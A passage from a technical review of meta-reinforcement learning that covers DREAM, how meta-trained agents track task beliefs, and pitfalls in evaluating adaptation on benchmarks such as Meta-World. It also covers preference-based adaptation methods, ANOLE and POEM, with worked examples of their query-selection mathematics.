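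Liu and colleagues prove that optimising the two objectives gives the highest possible return after exploration, provided that the networks are flexible enough and one exploration episode can reveal everything relevant. They also prove, in a simple case that uses a table instead of networks, that RL² needs more samples than DREAM to learn the best exploration, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

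They tested DREAM in a grid world where coloured buses led to four possible goals, and the buses' destinations changed between tasks. The agent had one episode of 20 steps to explore and one to exploit. DREAM rode all the useful buses in the first episode, or read a map when there was one, and took the right bus straight away in the second. A variant of RL² and another method that also uses task identifiers did no better than an agent that had not explored, and VariBAD eventually matched their scores. They also calculated the best score posterior sampling could achieve with a perfect belief about the task, and it was below DREAM's.

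The penalty on information mattered only where there were distractions. Without the penalty, DREAM spent its exploration on grey buses that led nowhere useful. In a 3D world where the agent had to read a sign from camera images, only DREAM learned to do so, while the other methods avoided all the objects so as not to pick the wrong one. These tests show clearly that the problem exists, but Liu and colleagues designed or modified them to require this kind of exploration. The 3D world had only three versions, and a cooking test of generalisation held out just one of 64 tasks.

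DREAM also assumes that the agent's reward during exploration doesn't count. Beck and colleagues note that it may do badly when the agent has too few exploration episodes, or none. DREAM needs an identifier for every training task, but if each task is a user, a username is enough.

### What memory-based agents learn to track

A recurrent network might learn to keep a belief about its task without a decoder or any other prompting. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 14 families of short problems with computable Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten families the agent predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a biased coin, and the other four were two-armed bandits. Each problem lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per family.

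The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents, both in their predictions and in the rewards they earned. Different training runs also converged on the same behaviour. But two agents can behave alike for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues compared their internal states too. For the coin, the optimal predictor stores only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's memory into the optimal agent's state, and found that the optimal agent nearly always gave the same output from the translated state.

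Translation in the other direction was less reliable. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network's memory in different states, so the counts alone don't determine the memory. The network apparently stores the belief along with details it doesn't need. On the bandits, translating the states often worked about as well for an untrained network, whose random connections preserve most of their input. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

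Mikulik and colleagues say their result requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training reaches it. Either condition may fail on harder problems. RL² performed worse than the best strategy on long bandit problems, and the Adaptive Agent apparently did not use its information about how many episodes remained.

### The training tasks as a prior

Bayes' rule requires a starting belief, or prior, and for a meta-trained agent this is the training distribution. The outer loop maximises the average return over the training tasks, so the best policy it can find is Bayes-optimal for an agent that expects tasks in the proportions it trained on.

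The two-armed bandit shows how strongly this can affect an agent. The estimates in the last section assumed that every payout probability was equally likely. Suppose instead that the payout probabilities of the training arms followed a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9. The best estimate after $w$ wins and $l$ losses is then $(w+9)/(w+l+10)$. After three losses and no wins, an agent trained on the evenly spread arms estimates the arm's probability at 0.20, while one trained on the high-paying arms estimates it at 0.69 and may well keep pulling it. Each estimate is correct for the arms that agent trained on. In personalisation, the prior is the mix of users in the training set, which puts people with unusual preferences at a disadvantage.

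More evidence eventually corrects a skewed prior, but not a prior of zero. If no training goal was at the eighth point, an ideal agent that found the other seven empty would have no possible task left, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. A trained network would still output some action, but nothing in its training would have determined which one.

The agent also will not notice that anything is unusual. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards ambiguity, meaning they act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. They also maximise the average return and ignore how much it varies, whereas people tend to avoid both risk and ambiguity. The paper changes the meta-training procedure to make agents sensitive to each, and finds that this works on basic decision problems.

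Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on a task outside VariBAD's training distribution, the encoder will update the belief wrongly and the policy will choose poor actions when given a belief unlike those it was trained on. They suggest using the decoder's prediction errors as a warning, but did not test this. The encoder, the decoder and probably the policy would then need more training on the new task, so adaptation would again require changing the agent's weights.

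## Testing whether a policy adapts

An agent outputs actions even when its belief about the task is wrong, so researchers have to measure whether it has adapted. A high score alone is not enough evidence, because the agent may have been good at the task before it saw any data, or may have succeeded by luck after enough tries.

### A test procedure

1. Set aside the test tasks before training starts. Set aside a separate group of tasks for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.
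2. Fix the adaptation budget, which is the number of episodes, gradient steps or preference queries the agent gets on each new task.
3. Record performance after every episode or query. Between tasks, clear the agent's memory or restore its original weights.
4. On the same tasks, run a policy that does not adapt, an agent that is told the task, and an ordinary multi-task policy fine-tuned with the same budget.
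5. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and report each task's result along with the average.

The separate group in step 1 matters because the best of many training runs owes part of its score to luck. If the designer picks the run by its score on the test tasks, that score will be too high.

The comparisons in step 4 give a range for judging the score. On the half circle, this runs from about 7 without adaptation to 53 for an agent told the goal. The comparison with fine-tuning shows whether meta-training helped, since an ordinary policy may adapt just as well. Giving the agent data from the wrong task is a further check. If its score doesn't fall, it was not using the data, which is the memorisation problem that Yin and colleagues described.

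### Why one final score misleads

Suppose policy A succeeds on 60% of attempts before adapting and 62% afterwards, while policy B goes from 35% to 60%. A finishes slightly ahead, but it gained only 2 points, while B gained 25. If an agent that is told the task succeeds 65% of the time, A closed 40% of its gap to that agent (2 of 5 points) and B closed 83% (25 of 30). Only B's improvement is good evidence that the policy learns from its data, though a user who has to use the agent during the early episodes may still be better off with A.

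The gain can also mislead, because some methods are designed to start badly. In the earlier example with two losses, one gradient step from MAML's starting point reduced the total loss by about 2.47, but the result was only about 0.67 lower than the loss of the jointly trained weight without adaptation. The no-adaptation comparison should therefore include a policy trained to do well without adapting, as well as the agent's own first episode.

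An agent can score well with little visible adaptation. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that their agent, MetaBFM, matched a standard meta-RL agent on 45 robot-arm tasks from its training set. But when they tracked the robot's gripper from one episode to the next, they saw that MetaBFM largely repeated its first attempt.

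### Counting repeated attempts

Another way to overrate an agent is to give it several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt and learns nothing between attempts. It fails three times in a row with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, so it succeeds at least once 65.7% of the time. A chart of the share of tasks solved so far would rise from 30% to 51% to 65.7%, which looks like a learning curve.

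Plotting the success rate of each attempt separately avoids this, because the line stays flat at 30% for an agent that learns nothing. The agent has to make all three attempts on every task, even the ones it has already solved, because if it stops after a success, the remaining tasks are harder than average. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, averaging 30%. Among the tasks it failed the first time, its success rate on the second attempt is about 24%, so an agent that learns nothing appears to get worse.

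The agent would solve about 57% of the same mixture of tasks within three attempts, so 65.7% is not the right baseline for every test. The designer can measure the right baseline by running the agent three times on each task and clearing its memory between attempts.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when failures do little harm and a program can recognise a correct answer. Even then, the result needs to be compared with the cleared-memory baseline, because the benefit of learning may be small. On the eight-point circle, an agent that guesses a point at random in each episode finds the goal within three episodes 33% of the time, compared with 37.5% for an agent that never repeats a wrong guess.

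### What the benchmarks can show

The simulated locomotion families take little compute to run, and an agent can soon identify the task from their frequent rewards. They are useful for comparing how much training different methods need. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) used them to test GLiBRL. Like VariBAD, GLiBRL keeps a belief about the task, but it models each task as a linear function of learned features, so it can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It matched or beat RL², VariBAD and a transformer method with a tenth of their training steps, and its returns were up to 1.8 times PEARL's. But these families are too narrow to show much about adapting to new kinds of task.

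Meta-World is a harder benchmark, with 50 kinds of task for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or placing an object on a shelf. Its ML1 test uses one kind of task and varies the goal position. ML10 has 10 kinds of task for training and ML45 has 45, and each has five more for testing that are not used in training. The standard score is the average success rate on those five, so fully solving one adds 20 percentage points.

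That average can depend heavily on one task. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) trained MAML on ML10 and reported an average success rate of 13.2% on the held-out tasks. Success rates were 42% for closing a door, 20% for sweeping an object into a hole, 4% for opening a drawer, and 0% for the other two tasks. Closing a door accounted for almost two thirds of the average, and the agent had practised opening doors in training. On the shelf task, one gradient step clearly raised the return although the success rate was zero, so a plot of returns alone would have made the adaptation look successful.

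Generated worlds, such as the one used for the Adaptive Agent, can supply thousands of test tasks. The same generator produces the training tasks, so test results are weak evidence about tasks it can't produce, but the designer controls exactly what changes. Grigsby and colleagues built ColorGrid, a grid world where each cell has its own reward and the layout can be shuffled so that any two cells are neighbours. They held out layouts and reward functions separately. An agent based on RL² had to train on many layouts and many reward functions before it did well on new ones. Methods trained without any rewards could adapt to new rewards in one fixed layout, but they failed when training covered several layouts.

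MetaBFM combines the two approaches. In one of its modes it follows rewards as an ordinary meta-RL agent does. In another it looks for the vector $z$ that best explains the rewards seen so far,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a learned description of each state, and then follows a policy trained for that $z$. Grigsby and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies, using only the reward for walking forwards. They then rewarded walking backwards, crouching, and walking in a crouch. The standard meta-RL agent failed to follow the new rewards. MetaBFM's reward-fitting mode kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task used in training, although it was weaker than the standard agent at ordinary walking.

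This kind of split is the most relevant for personalisation because a new user brings new preferences to familiar software. A test should therefore hold out preferences, not only screens or documents.

### How Meta-World scores became incomparable

Researchers often copy a rival method's score from its publication, which is a valid comparison only if the benchmark has not changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a new set of reward functions (V2) had overwritten Meta-World's original set (V1), and that later publications compared results across the two. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task.

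The clearest damage was in multi-task training, where the agent knows which task it is on. The publication that introduced a method called MOORE had compared it with two others. McLean and colleagues reran all three on MT10, a set of ten tasks, with both sets of rewards:

| Method | Success rate in the earlier comparison | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% (V1) | 71.4% | 84.9% |
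| PaCo | 85.4% (V2) | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% (V2) | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization came last in the earlier comparison because its score came from the V1 rewards. When every method used V2, it narrowly ranked first. On MT50, which uses all 50 tasks, Soft Modularization scored 65.8%, but *Meta-World+* gives MOORE's V2 score as 65.3% in one place and 72.0% in another, so the correct order is less certain. A fourth method, PCGrad, had a published score of 90% on MT10 but reached only 70.5% in the rerun, probably because the original experiments used a version of the benchmark that no longer exists.

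For meta-RL, McLean and colleagues gave each agent ten episodes to adapt to a held-out task, then scored it on three episodes for each goal position. Over ten training runs, MAML with V1, MAML with V2 and RL² with V2 showed no statistical difference. RL² with V1 did much worse, probably because RL²'s network takes the raw reward as an input. MAML scored about the same whether it had trained on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task. The researchers call the overall performance modest. They advise others to state which version they use and to run the rival methods themselves.

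The reward functions are not the only difference between tests with the same name:

- **Episode length.** *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) ran the benchmark's own scripted policies. With 150 steps per episode, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on 42 of the 50 tasks, and with 200 steps they did so on all 50. Atamuradov used 150 steps, while Najar and colleagues used 500.
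- **Visibility of the goal.** According to *Meta-World+*, meta-RL agents do not see the goal's position. Najar and colleagues showed it to their agents on ML10 and ML45.
- **What counts as one task.** *MATE* (2026) uses the name ML10 for a test that draws a new kind of task in every episode, so identifying the task in one episode does not help in the next. Its training tasks also include sweeping an object into a hole, which the standard ML10 holds out.

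### Newer results

Because of these differences, the latest results can't be ranked together. The comparison by You and Kurniawati is the closest to a fair one because every method used the V2 rewards, though the scores for several rival methods came from an earlier publication. GLiBRL had the highest average success on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45. When they also ranked seven of the methods on each task throughout training, MAML had a slightly better average rank than GLiBRL on ML10 (2.25 against 2.50) and a slightly worse one on ML45 (2.48 against 2.32).

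Other recent results conflict. METTA succeeded in more than half of its attempts at the held-out tasks in both tests, whereas MetaBFM failed to generalise to ML45's five held-out tasks in either its reward-following or its reward-fitting mode. The agents differed in training data and number of episodes, so the cause is unclear. MetaBFM did adapt when Grigsby and colleagues set a simpler new goal, moving to a hidden position that the robot could already reach, so it could apparently work out a new goal but not produce a new skill.

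Learning a task from examples is a different test from discovering it through rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) fine-tunes an imitation policy on a few examples of each held-out task and reaches 56.8% on ML10 and 37.5% on ML45.

### Is ordinary fine-tuning just as good?

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) present the strongest challenge to meta-RL in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They argued that most tests of meta-RL use variations of one task, such as running in different directions, and that adapting to a different task is harder. They trained one policy on many tasks without meta-learning, fine-tuned it on a new one, and compared it with three meta-RL methods in environments where the agent observes images.

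| Environment | Training tasks | New tasks | Adaptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | 100 to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | 2 million steps | Fine-tuning did best; Reptile improved less; RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, a robot arm with sparse rewards | 10 | 1, in each of 5 splits | Practice, with 0 to 2 demonstrations | Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile; PEARL did not improve |
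| Atari games | Up to 10 | 5 | 100,000 steps | Fine-tuning and Reptile had no consistent advantage over training from scratch; PEARL did not improve |

The no-adaptation comparison was especially informative on RLBench because the multi-task policy could already do some of the tasks before any fine-tuning. It succeeded on 63% of attempts at pressing a button, 36% at picking up a cup, 3% at turning on a lamp, and none at the other two tasks. PEARL started at about the same level and stayed there, so its final score alone would have made what it learned in training look like adaptation. When Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned PEARL's weights on three new Atari games, it did about as well as the other fine-tuned agents.

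The budgets limit what we can conclude from these results about few-shot adaptation. Two million steps is far more than a handful of episodes, and it favours methods that can keep changing their weights. There are also only 10 training tasks on RLBench and Atari, which Mandi and colleagues acknowledge is a small number.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Mandi and colleagues assumed that an agent can always recognise its task from a single observation, as a person can tell Pong from Breakout. If the image already identifies the task, training does little to make PEARL learn from its recent experience. They suggest that this is why PEARL failed, and it did adapt when the tasks were variations of pressing a button. Two users of the same program may want opposite things from an identical screen, but this experiment excluded such cases.

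The running robots of Finn and colleagues fit this explanation, since their training tasks conflicted and ordinary pretraining sometimes hurt their performance. However, Mandi and colleagues cite one study in which pretraining on variations of a task and then fine-tuning did about as well as meta-RL on standard benchmarks, and another in which fine-tuning beat RL² and MAML on Meta-World's held-out tasks. Ambiguous tasks therefore do not guarantee that meta-RL will do better.

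Later work has not settled the question for small budgets. The experiments in You and Kurniawati and in METTA compare meta-RL methods with one another but leave out a fine-tuned multi-task policy. Adding one, fine-tuned on the same few episodes, would show how much of the methods' success depends on meta-training.

### Testing with human feedback

When an agent adapts to a person's answers, the plot should show performance against the number of queries, starting from zero. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer, so 20 queries would take a person 60 to 100 seconds. The agent may also need practice episodes to produce the clips it shows, and the test should count those episodes separately.

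The test results should also include how often the answers are wrong. The designer can set this error rate for a simulated user and try several values, but has to estimate it for a real person, for example by asking some questions twice. If each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other, the two disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so 18% disagreement suggests an error rate of 10%. This estimate leaves out errors that a person makes consistently, for example after misunderstanding the instructions. The error rate also depends on the questions, because people make more mistakes when two clips are nearly equally good.

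A simulated user normally answers according to the same reward function that later scores the agent, so the test measures how well the agent recovers that function but not whether the function matches what anyone wants. With real users, the researcher can show each person the behaviour of the adapted and unadapted agents in random order, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer. If adaptation made no difference, the adapted agent would be preferred in 15 or more of 20 independent comparisons only about 2% of the time.

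Even if the adapted agent clearly wins, it may have improved in a general way that any user would have liked. To test for personalisation, the researcher can adapt a second copy of the agent to somebody else's answers and include it in the comparison. Running the whole test with both real and simulated users, on the same agent and with the same number of queries, shows how far the simulated results carry over to real users.

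Averages can hide users whom the agent serves badly. Suppose the agent satisfies 90 users on 80% of attempts and the other 10 on 20%, for an average of 74%. A change that moves the two groups to 85% and 10% raises the average to 77.5% but halves the smaller group's success rate. The interquartile mean, which *Meta-World+* uses to summarise training runs, would be a poor choice here because it discards the lowest quarter of the results.

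Results for the worst-served users also need care, because some users will look badly served by chance. If 100 users each make ten attempts and the true success rate is 70% for every user, about five of them will see four or fewer successes. The researcher should identify the lowest-scoring group from one set of attempts and measure its success rate on a separate set.

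## Choosing a policy from a person's comparisons

A policy that takes a task embedding as input, like PEARL's, has already learned a behaviour for each task in its range. To adapt it to a new user, the agent only has to find the embedding that suits them. PEARL infers the embedding from rewards, but a user who compares two trajectories gives at most one bit of information per answer, and some answers will be wrong. The agent therefore has to choose its questions carefully and avoid discarding the right embedding because of one wrong answer.

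### ANOLE's candidates

Ren and colleagues designed ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE) for this problem. The "oracle" is whoever answers the questions. ANOLE trains its policy and critic much as PEARL does, but without the encoder. Instead, each training task has its own Gaussian distribution over five-dimensional embeddings, and training adjusts the mean and variance directly.

ANOLE also trains a preference predictor, which estimates how likely a user with embedding $z$ is to prefer one clip to another. It is a Bradley–Terry model with a learned score $g$ for every step:

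$$f(\tau^{(1)} \succ \tau^{(2)};\, z) = \frac{\exp \sum_t g(s^{(1)}_t, a^{(1)}_t; z)}{\exp \sum_t g(s^{(1)}_t, a^{(1)}_t; z) + \exp \sum_t g(s^{(2)}_t, a^{(2)}_t; z)}.$$

The predictor learns from pairs of 64-step clips, and the training tasks' reward functions supply the correct answers. At meta-test, the agent then finds an embedding in four steps:

1. Draw a pool of candidate embeddings from the training tasks' Gaussians.
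2. Pick two recorded clips and ask the user which is better.
3. Compare the answer with the predictor's answer for each candidate, and add one to the candidate's mismatch count if they differ. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the questions run out.
4. Give the policy the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

After $k$ questions, the mismatch count of candidate $z$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z; \mathcal{Q}_k) = \sum_{(\tau \succ \tau') \in \mathcal{Q}_k} \mathbb{I}\big[f(\tau \succ \tau'; z) < f(\tau' \succ \tau; z)\big],$$

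where $\mathcal{Q}_k$ contains the pairs so far, each with the user's preferred clip first, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The clips come from experience stored during training, so the agent needs the user's answers but no practice episodes. Reusing stored clips depends on ANOLE's main assumption, that tasks differ only in their rewards. If the new user's robot were heavier than the training robots, the clips might show movements it could not make, and the policy might fail even with the right embedding. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that ANOLE cannot handle changes in dynamics.

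### A guessing game with lies

Choosing the questions resembles a game that Rényi and Ulam described independently. One player thinks of an item, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be false. In ANOLE's version, the item is the user's embedding and each question is a pair of clips. The predictor gives an answer for each candidate embedding, so every pair splits the candidates into two groups by predicted answer.

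If all the answers were correct, ten questions could distinguish $2^{10} = 1024$ candidates, because each question could halve the pool. Ren and colleagues allow for two wrong answers out of ten. The errors can then occur in

$$\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2} = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56$$

ways, so each candidate could give rise to 56 different sequences of answers. Two candidates that share a sequence cannot be told apart when it occurs. There are only 1024 sequences, and $1024/56 \approx 18.3$, so no strategy can guarantee to identify the right candidate among more than 18. Five questions would be enough for 18 candidates if the user never made a mistake.

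ANOLE's pool therefore contains 18 candidates. That is plenty when the tasks differ only in the direction of running. If the candidates' directions are random, the closest is on average about 9.5 degrees from the one the user wants. The match is much rougher when users differ in many ways. For a user with ten independent either-or preferences, the best of 18 random candidates would match about eight on average.

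### Berlekamp's volume

To choose each question, the agent needs a measure of how much uncertainty remains. Counting the candidates that have no mismatches would ignore the possibility of errors. ANOLE instead uses Berlekamp's volume, which Berlekamp introduced in 1968 in work on noisy communication channels. Suppose there are $K$ questions in total and at most $K_E$ wrong answers. A candidate with $m$ mismatches after $k$ questions has the volume

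$$v(m, k) = \binom{K-k}{0} + \binom{K-k}{1} + \dots + \binom{K-k}{K_E - m}.$$

If this is the right candidate, its $m$ mismatches are errors that the user has already made. The formula counts the ways in which the remaining answers could go wrong without exceeding the limit. A candidate with more than $K_E$ mismatches has a volume of zero. For $K = 10$ and $K_E = 2$, the values are:

| Questions left | No mismatches | 1 mismatch | 2 mismatches |
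|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | – | – |
| 9 | 46 | 10 | – |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total volume is the sum over all candidates, which starts at $18 \times 56 = 1008$. Each question divides this total between its two possible answers. A candidate with a volume of 56, for example, contributes 46 to the answer it predicts and 10 to the other. No question can change the sum of the two parts, but a good one makes them nearly equal, so that either answer removes about half of the uncertainty. ANOLE chooses the pair of clips whose worse outcome leaves the least volume:

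$$\min_{\tau^{(1)},\, \tau^{(2)}} \; \max\Big\{\mathrm{Vol}\big(\mathcal{Q}_k^{(1) \succ (2)}\big),\; \mathrm{Vol}\big(\mathcal{Q}_k^{(2) \succ (1)}\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Vol}$ is the total volume, and the superscripts show which clip the user prefers. A first question that splits the candidates 9 to 9 leaves a total volume of $9 \times 46 + 9 \times 10 = 504$ whatever the answer. A question that splits them 15 to 3 leaves either 720 or 288, so ANOLE would choose the even split.

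The volume matters most late in the search. Suppose five questions remain, one candidate has no mismatches, two have one mismatch each, and the rest have been ruled out. A greedy search that considers only candidates without mismatches would have just one left, so it would choose its last five questions arbitrarily. Berlekamp's volume includes all three candidates and equals $16 + 6 + 6 = 28$. A question on which all three agree would leave a volume of 21 in the worse case, while one that separates the first candidate from the other two would leave 15. ANOLE therefore keeps testing the leading candidate against the others, so the right one can still be chosen after an early mistaken answer.

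If every question halved the volume, ten questions would reduce it to 1, and exactly one candidate would then be consistent with at most two errors. In practice, the agent picks the best of 100 random pairs from its stored experience, and there may be no pair among them that halves the volume. Prediction errors may also cause some of the mismatches, and these count towards the same limit of two. If the volume is still above 1 after the last question, ANOLE returns the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

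### Tests with simulated answers

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six families of simulated running tasks, which varied the robot's direction, speed or destination. A program answered each of ten questions by comparing the true returns of the two clips, then reversed the answer with probability 0.2. The expected number of errors was two, but the actual number varied. The chance of more than two is

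$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^9 - 45 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.32.$$

So in about a third of adaptations, the user made more mistakes than the volume calculation allowed for. The right candidate could still be chosen if it had fewer mismatches than the others, but this was not guaranteed.

Over eight training runs per family, ANOLE clearly outperformed the greedy search and a version of ANOLE that queried random pairs. The random-pair version still beat two adaptations of PEARL, whose encoders received the comparisons instead of rewards, even though one of these encoders had been trained on answers with the same 20% error rate. This suggests that much of ANOLE's advantage over PEARL comes from checking a pool of candidates, because the encoders learned little from binary answers.

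The researchers also varied the error rate from 0 to 30%. With no errors, the greedy search did as well as ANOLE. As errors became more frequent, both got worse, but ANOLE's performance fell less. Berlekamp's volume therefore helps only when some of the answers are wrong.

The benefit also depends on which mistakes people make. In another test, the simulated user followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it was likely to be wrong only when two clips were almost equally good. Most of ANOLE's pairs had a clear winner, so the user made hardly any errors, and ANOLE, the greedy search and random questions performed about equally well. Error-tolerant questions are therefore most useful for people who sometimes press the wrong button or misread a clip, and less useful for people who make mistakes only when two clips are nearly equal.

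ANOLE normally needs the training tasks' reward functions, which would be a problem if the training tasks were real users. Ren and colleagues also meta-trained it on comparisons alone, using the predictor's score $g$ in place of the reward. This version significantly outperformed the PEARL methods, which had trained on true rewards.

### The human trial

People answered the questions in a smaller trial with three of the task families. Each participant saw the two trajectories as paths on a flat plot, along with the direction the robot was supposed to run, and chose the better path. Each family had 20 runs of ten questions, for a total of 600 answers.

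| Task | Average return with human answers |
|---|---|
| Cheetah, forwards or backwards | 1734.3 ± 10.3 |
| Ant, forwards or backwards | 931.1 ± 38.0 |
| Ant, any direction | 644.8 ± 63.2 |

The answers were wrong 6.2% of the time, and the returns were higher than in the simulations with 20% errors. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of sets of ten answers would contain more than two wrong ones, so ANOLE's allowance for errors was generous.

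The trial is useful evidence that people can answer ANOLE's questions accurately, but two of the three task families were very easy. When the only possible tasks are forwards and backwards, one correct answer to a clear question identifies the task. With ten such questions and a 6.2% error rate, a majority vote would pick the wrong direction about once in 10,000 runs. The trial also did not compare ANOLE with the greedy search or random questions, so it does not show whether choosing questions by volume helps with real people.

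The participants, like the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study, judged by an assigned goal, so the error rate measures only how accurately they applied it. People with their own wishes may be less consistent, and some wishes may not fit the model at all. Ren and colleagues note that preferences between whole trajectories can express more than a sum of rewards for individual steps. For example, a user who wants a robot to divide its time evenly between two rooms cares about the whole path, not the value of each position. Their simulated users, like those in most work of this kind, still relied on a sum of step rewards.

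### POEM: similar embeddings for similar preferences

ANOLE needs a predictor to infer what each answer implies about the embeddings. POEM, the method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025), instead arranges the embeddings so that the answers have a direct geometric meaning. It trains an encoder that turns each training task's data into an embedding. The encoder cannot take a person's comparisons as input, so POEM has to relate comparisons to embeddings through how similar the embeddings are.

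Let $z_0$ be the embedding of a user's task, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the embeddings of two other tasks, whose best policies are $\pi_1^\star$ and $\pi_2^\star$. POEM aims for a similarity measure $S$ with the property

$$S(z_0, z_1) \ge S(z_0, z_2) \iff \tau(\pi_1^\star) \succ \tau(\pi_2^\star) \;\text{ for this user},$$

where $\tau(\pi)$ is a trajectory that policy $\pi$ produces on the user's task. In other words, the user prefers the behaviour that would be best for the more similar task. On the half circle, suppose users always prefer the clip that ends nearer their goal, and that similarity falls with distance along the arc. The agent shows one clip that goes to 20 degrees and another that goes to 100 degrees. If the user prefers the first, their goal must be below 60 degrees, and the agent can discard every candidate above that.

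Meta-training combines four losses:

- A KL loss keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution.
- A reward loss trains a network to reconstruct each task's true reward from its embedding.
- A policy loss trains the policy to act optimally when it receives the embedding.
- A preference loss trains the similarities to match the true order of preference.

For the preference loss, Xu and Zhu use the Bradley–Terry model with similarities as scores. The predicted probability that a user with embedding $z_0$ prefers the behaviour for $z_1$ is

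$$\frac{e^{S(z_0, z_1)}}{e^{S(z_0, z_1)} + e^{S(z_0, z_2)}}.$$

At meta-test, the agent keeps a set $Z_k$ of candidates and picks two of them, $z'$ and $z''$, to compare. It chooses the pair that leaves the fewest candidates in the worse case:

$$\min_{z', z'' \in Z_k} \max\big\{|Z^{(1)}|,\, |Z^{(2)}|\big\},$$

where $Z^{(1)}$ contains the candidates more similar to $z'$ and $Z^{(2)}$ those more similar to $z''$, with an adjustment for an error level $\epsilon$. This is the same worst-case principle as ANOLE's, but it counts candidates and does not weight them by their past mismatches.

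### POEM's guarantee and results

Xu and Zhu prove that an encoder with the desired property exists and that the search then concentrates on the right embedding. After $k$ questions, the probability density at the user's true embedding is at least

$$\frac{\text{density before the first question}}{C_1 (1/2)^k + C_2 \log\frac{1+2\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. With $\epsilon = 0$ the logarithm vanishes, so the bound doubles with every answer, and the candidates converge to the true embedding. With errors, the bound levels off. If both constants were 1, ten error-free answers would guarantee a density 1,024 times the original, but with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the guarantee would be only about five times the original, and further questions would barely raise it.

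The proof assumes that the embeddings follow a standard normal distribution, that the order-preserving property holds exactly, and that the policy is optimal for every embedding, along with some milder conditions on the networks. The losses encourage all of this, but a trained network will achieve it only approximately. Training may also fail to find a suitable encoder, even when one is known to exist.

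The bound also suggests that POEM can tolerate errors on close calls. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\log\frac{1+2\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$ is the difference in similarity at which the user prefers one option with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, so the term looks like a margin for such errors. A careless answer to an easy question could do more harm, because it could lead POEM to eliminate the right candidate, whereas ANOLE would record one mismatch and continue to consider that candidate.

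Xu and Zhu tested POEM with up to ten questions on a cheetah and an ant that had to match a target speed, a humanoid that had to run in a given direction, and Meta-World's ML10. They report a substantial improvement over the methods they compared it with. ML10 is a much more varied test than ANOLE's running tasks, but they report accumulated reward rather than success rates. Reward can rise without any successes, as MAML's return did on ML10's shelf task.

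### Comparisons as context for a transformer

ANOLE and POEM both search explicitly for an embedding. Dong and colleagues leave the inference to a transformer, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), but give it comparisons instead of rewards. Their approach, in-context preference-based reinforcement learning, has two versions, both of which use comparisons in training and deployment.

In the step-wise version, the context is a trajectory with two proposed actions at every state and a label showing which was better:

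$$D^I = \{s_1, (a_1, a'_1, y_1), \ldots, s_H, (a_H, a'_H, y_H)\}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps. In the trajectory version, the context contains two whole trajectories and one label, $D^T = \{\xi, \xi', y\}$.

The simplest way to train on either kind of context is to keep DPT's objective, which is to predict the best action in a given state. Dong and colleagues call this DP²T. It shows whether comparisons contain enough information to identify a task, but it requires the best action for each training example, which is hard to find if nobody knows the reward.

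### Training without rewards or correct actions

For step-wise comparisons, in-context preference optimisation (ICPO) removes that requirement. The idea comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose some score $A(s, a \mid D)$ measured how good each action is, given the context. The policy $T$ that maximises the expected score while staying close to a reference policy $\pi^b$ would be

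$$T(a \mid s, D) \propto \pi^b(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s, a \mid D)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how close it has to stay. Solving this equation for $A$ expresses the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the Bradley–Terry model can train the policy directly. If the reference policy chooses actions at random, it cancels out. With $a^+$ as the preferred action and $a^-$ as the other one, ICPO maximises

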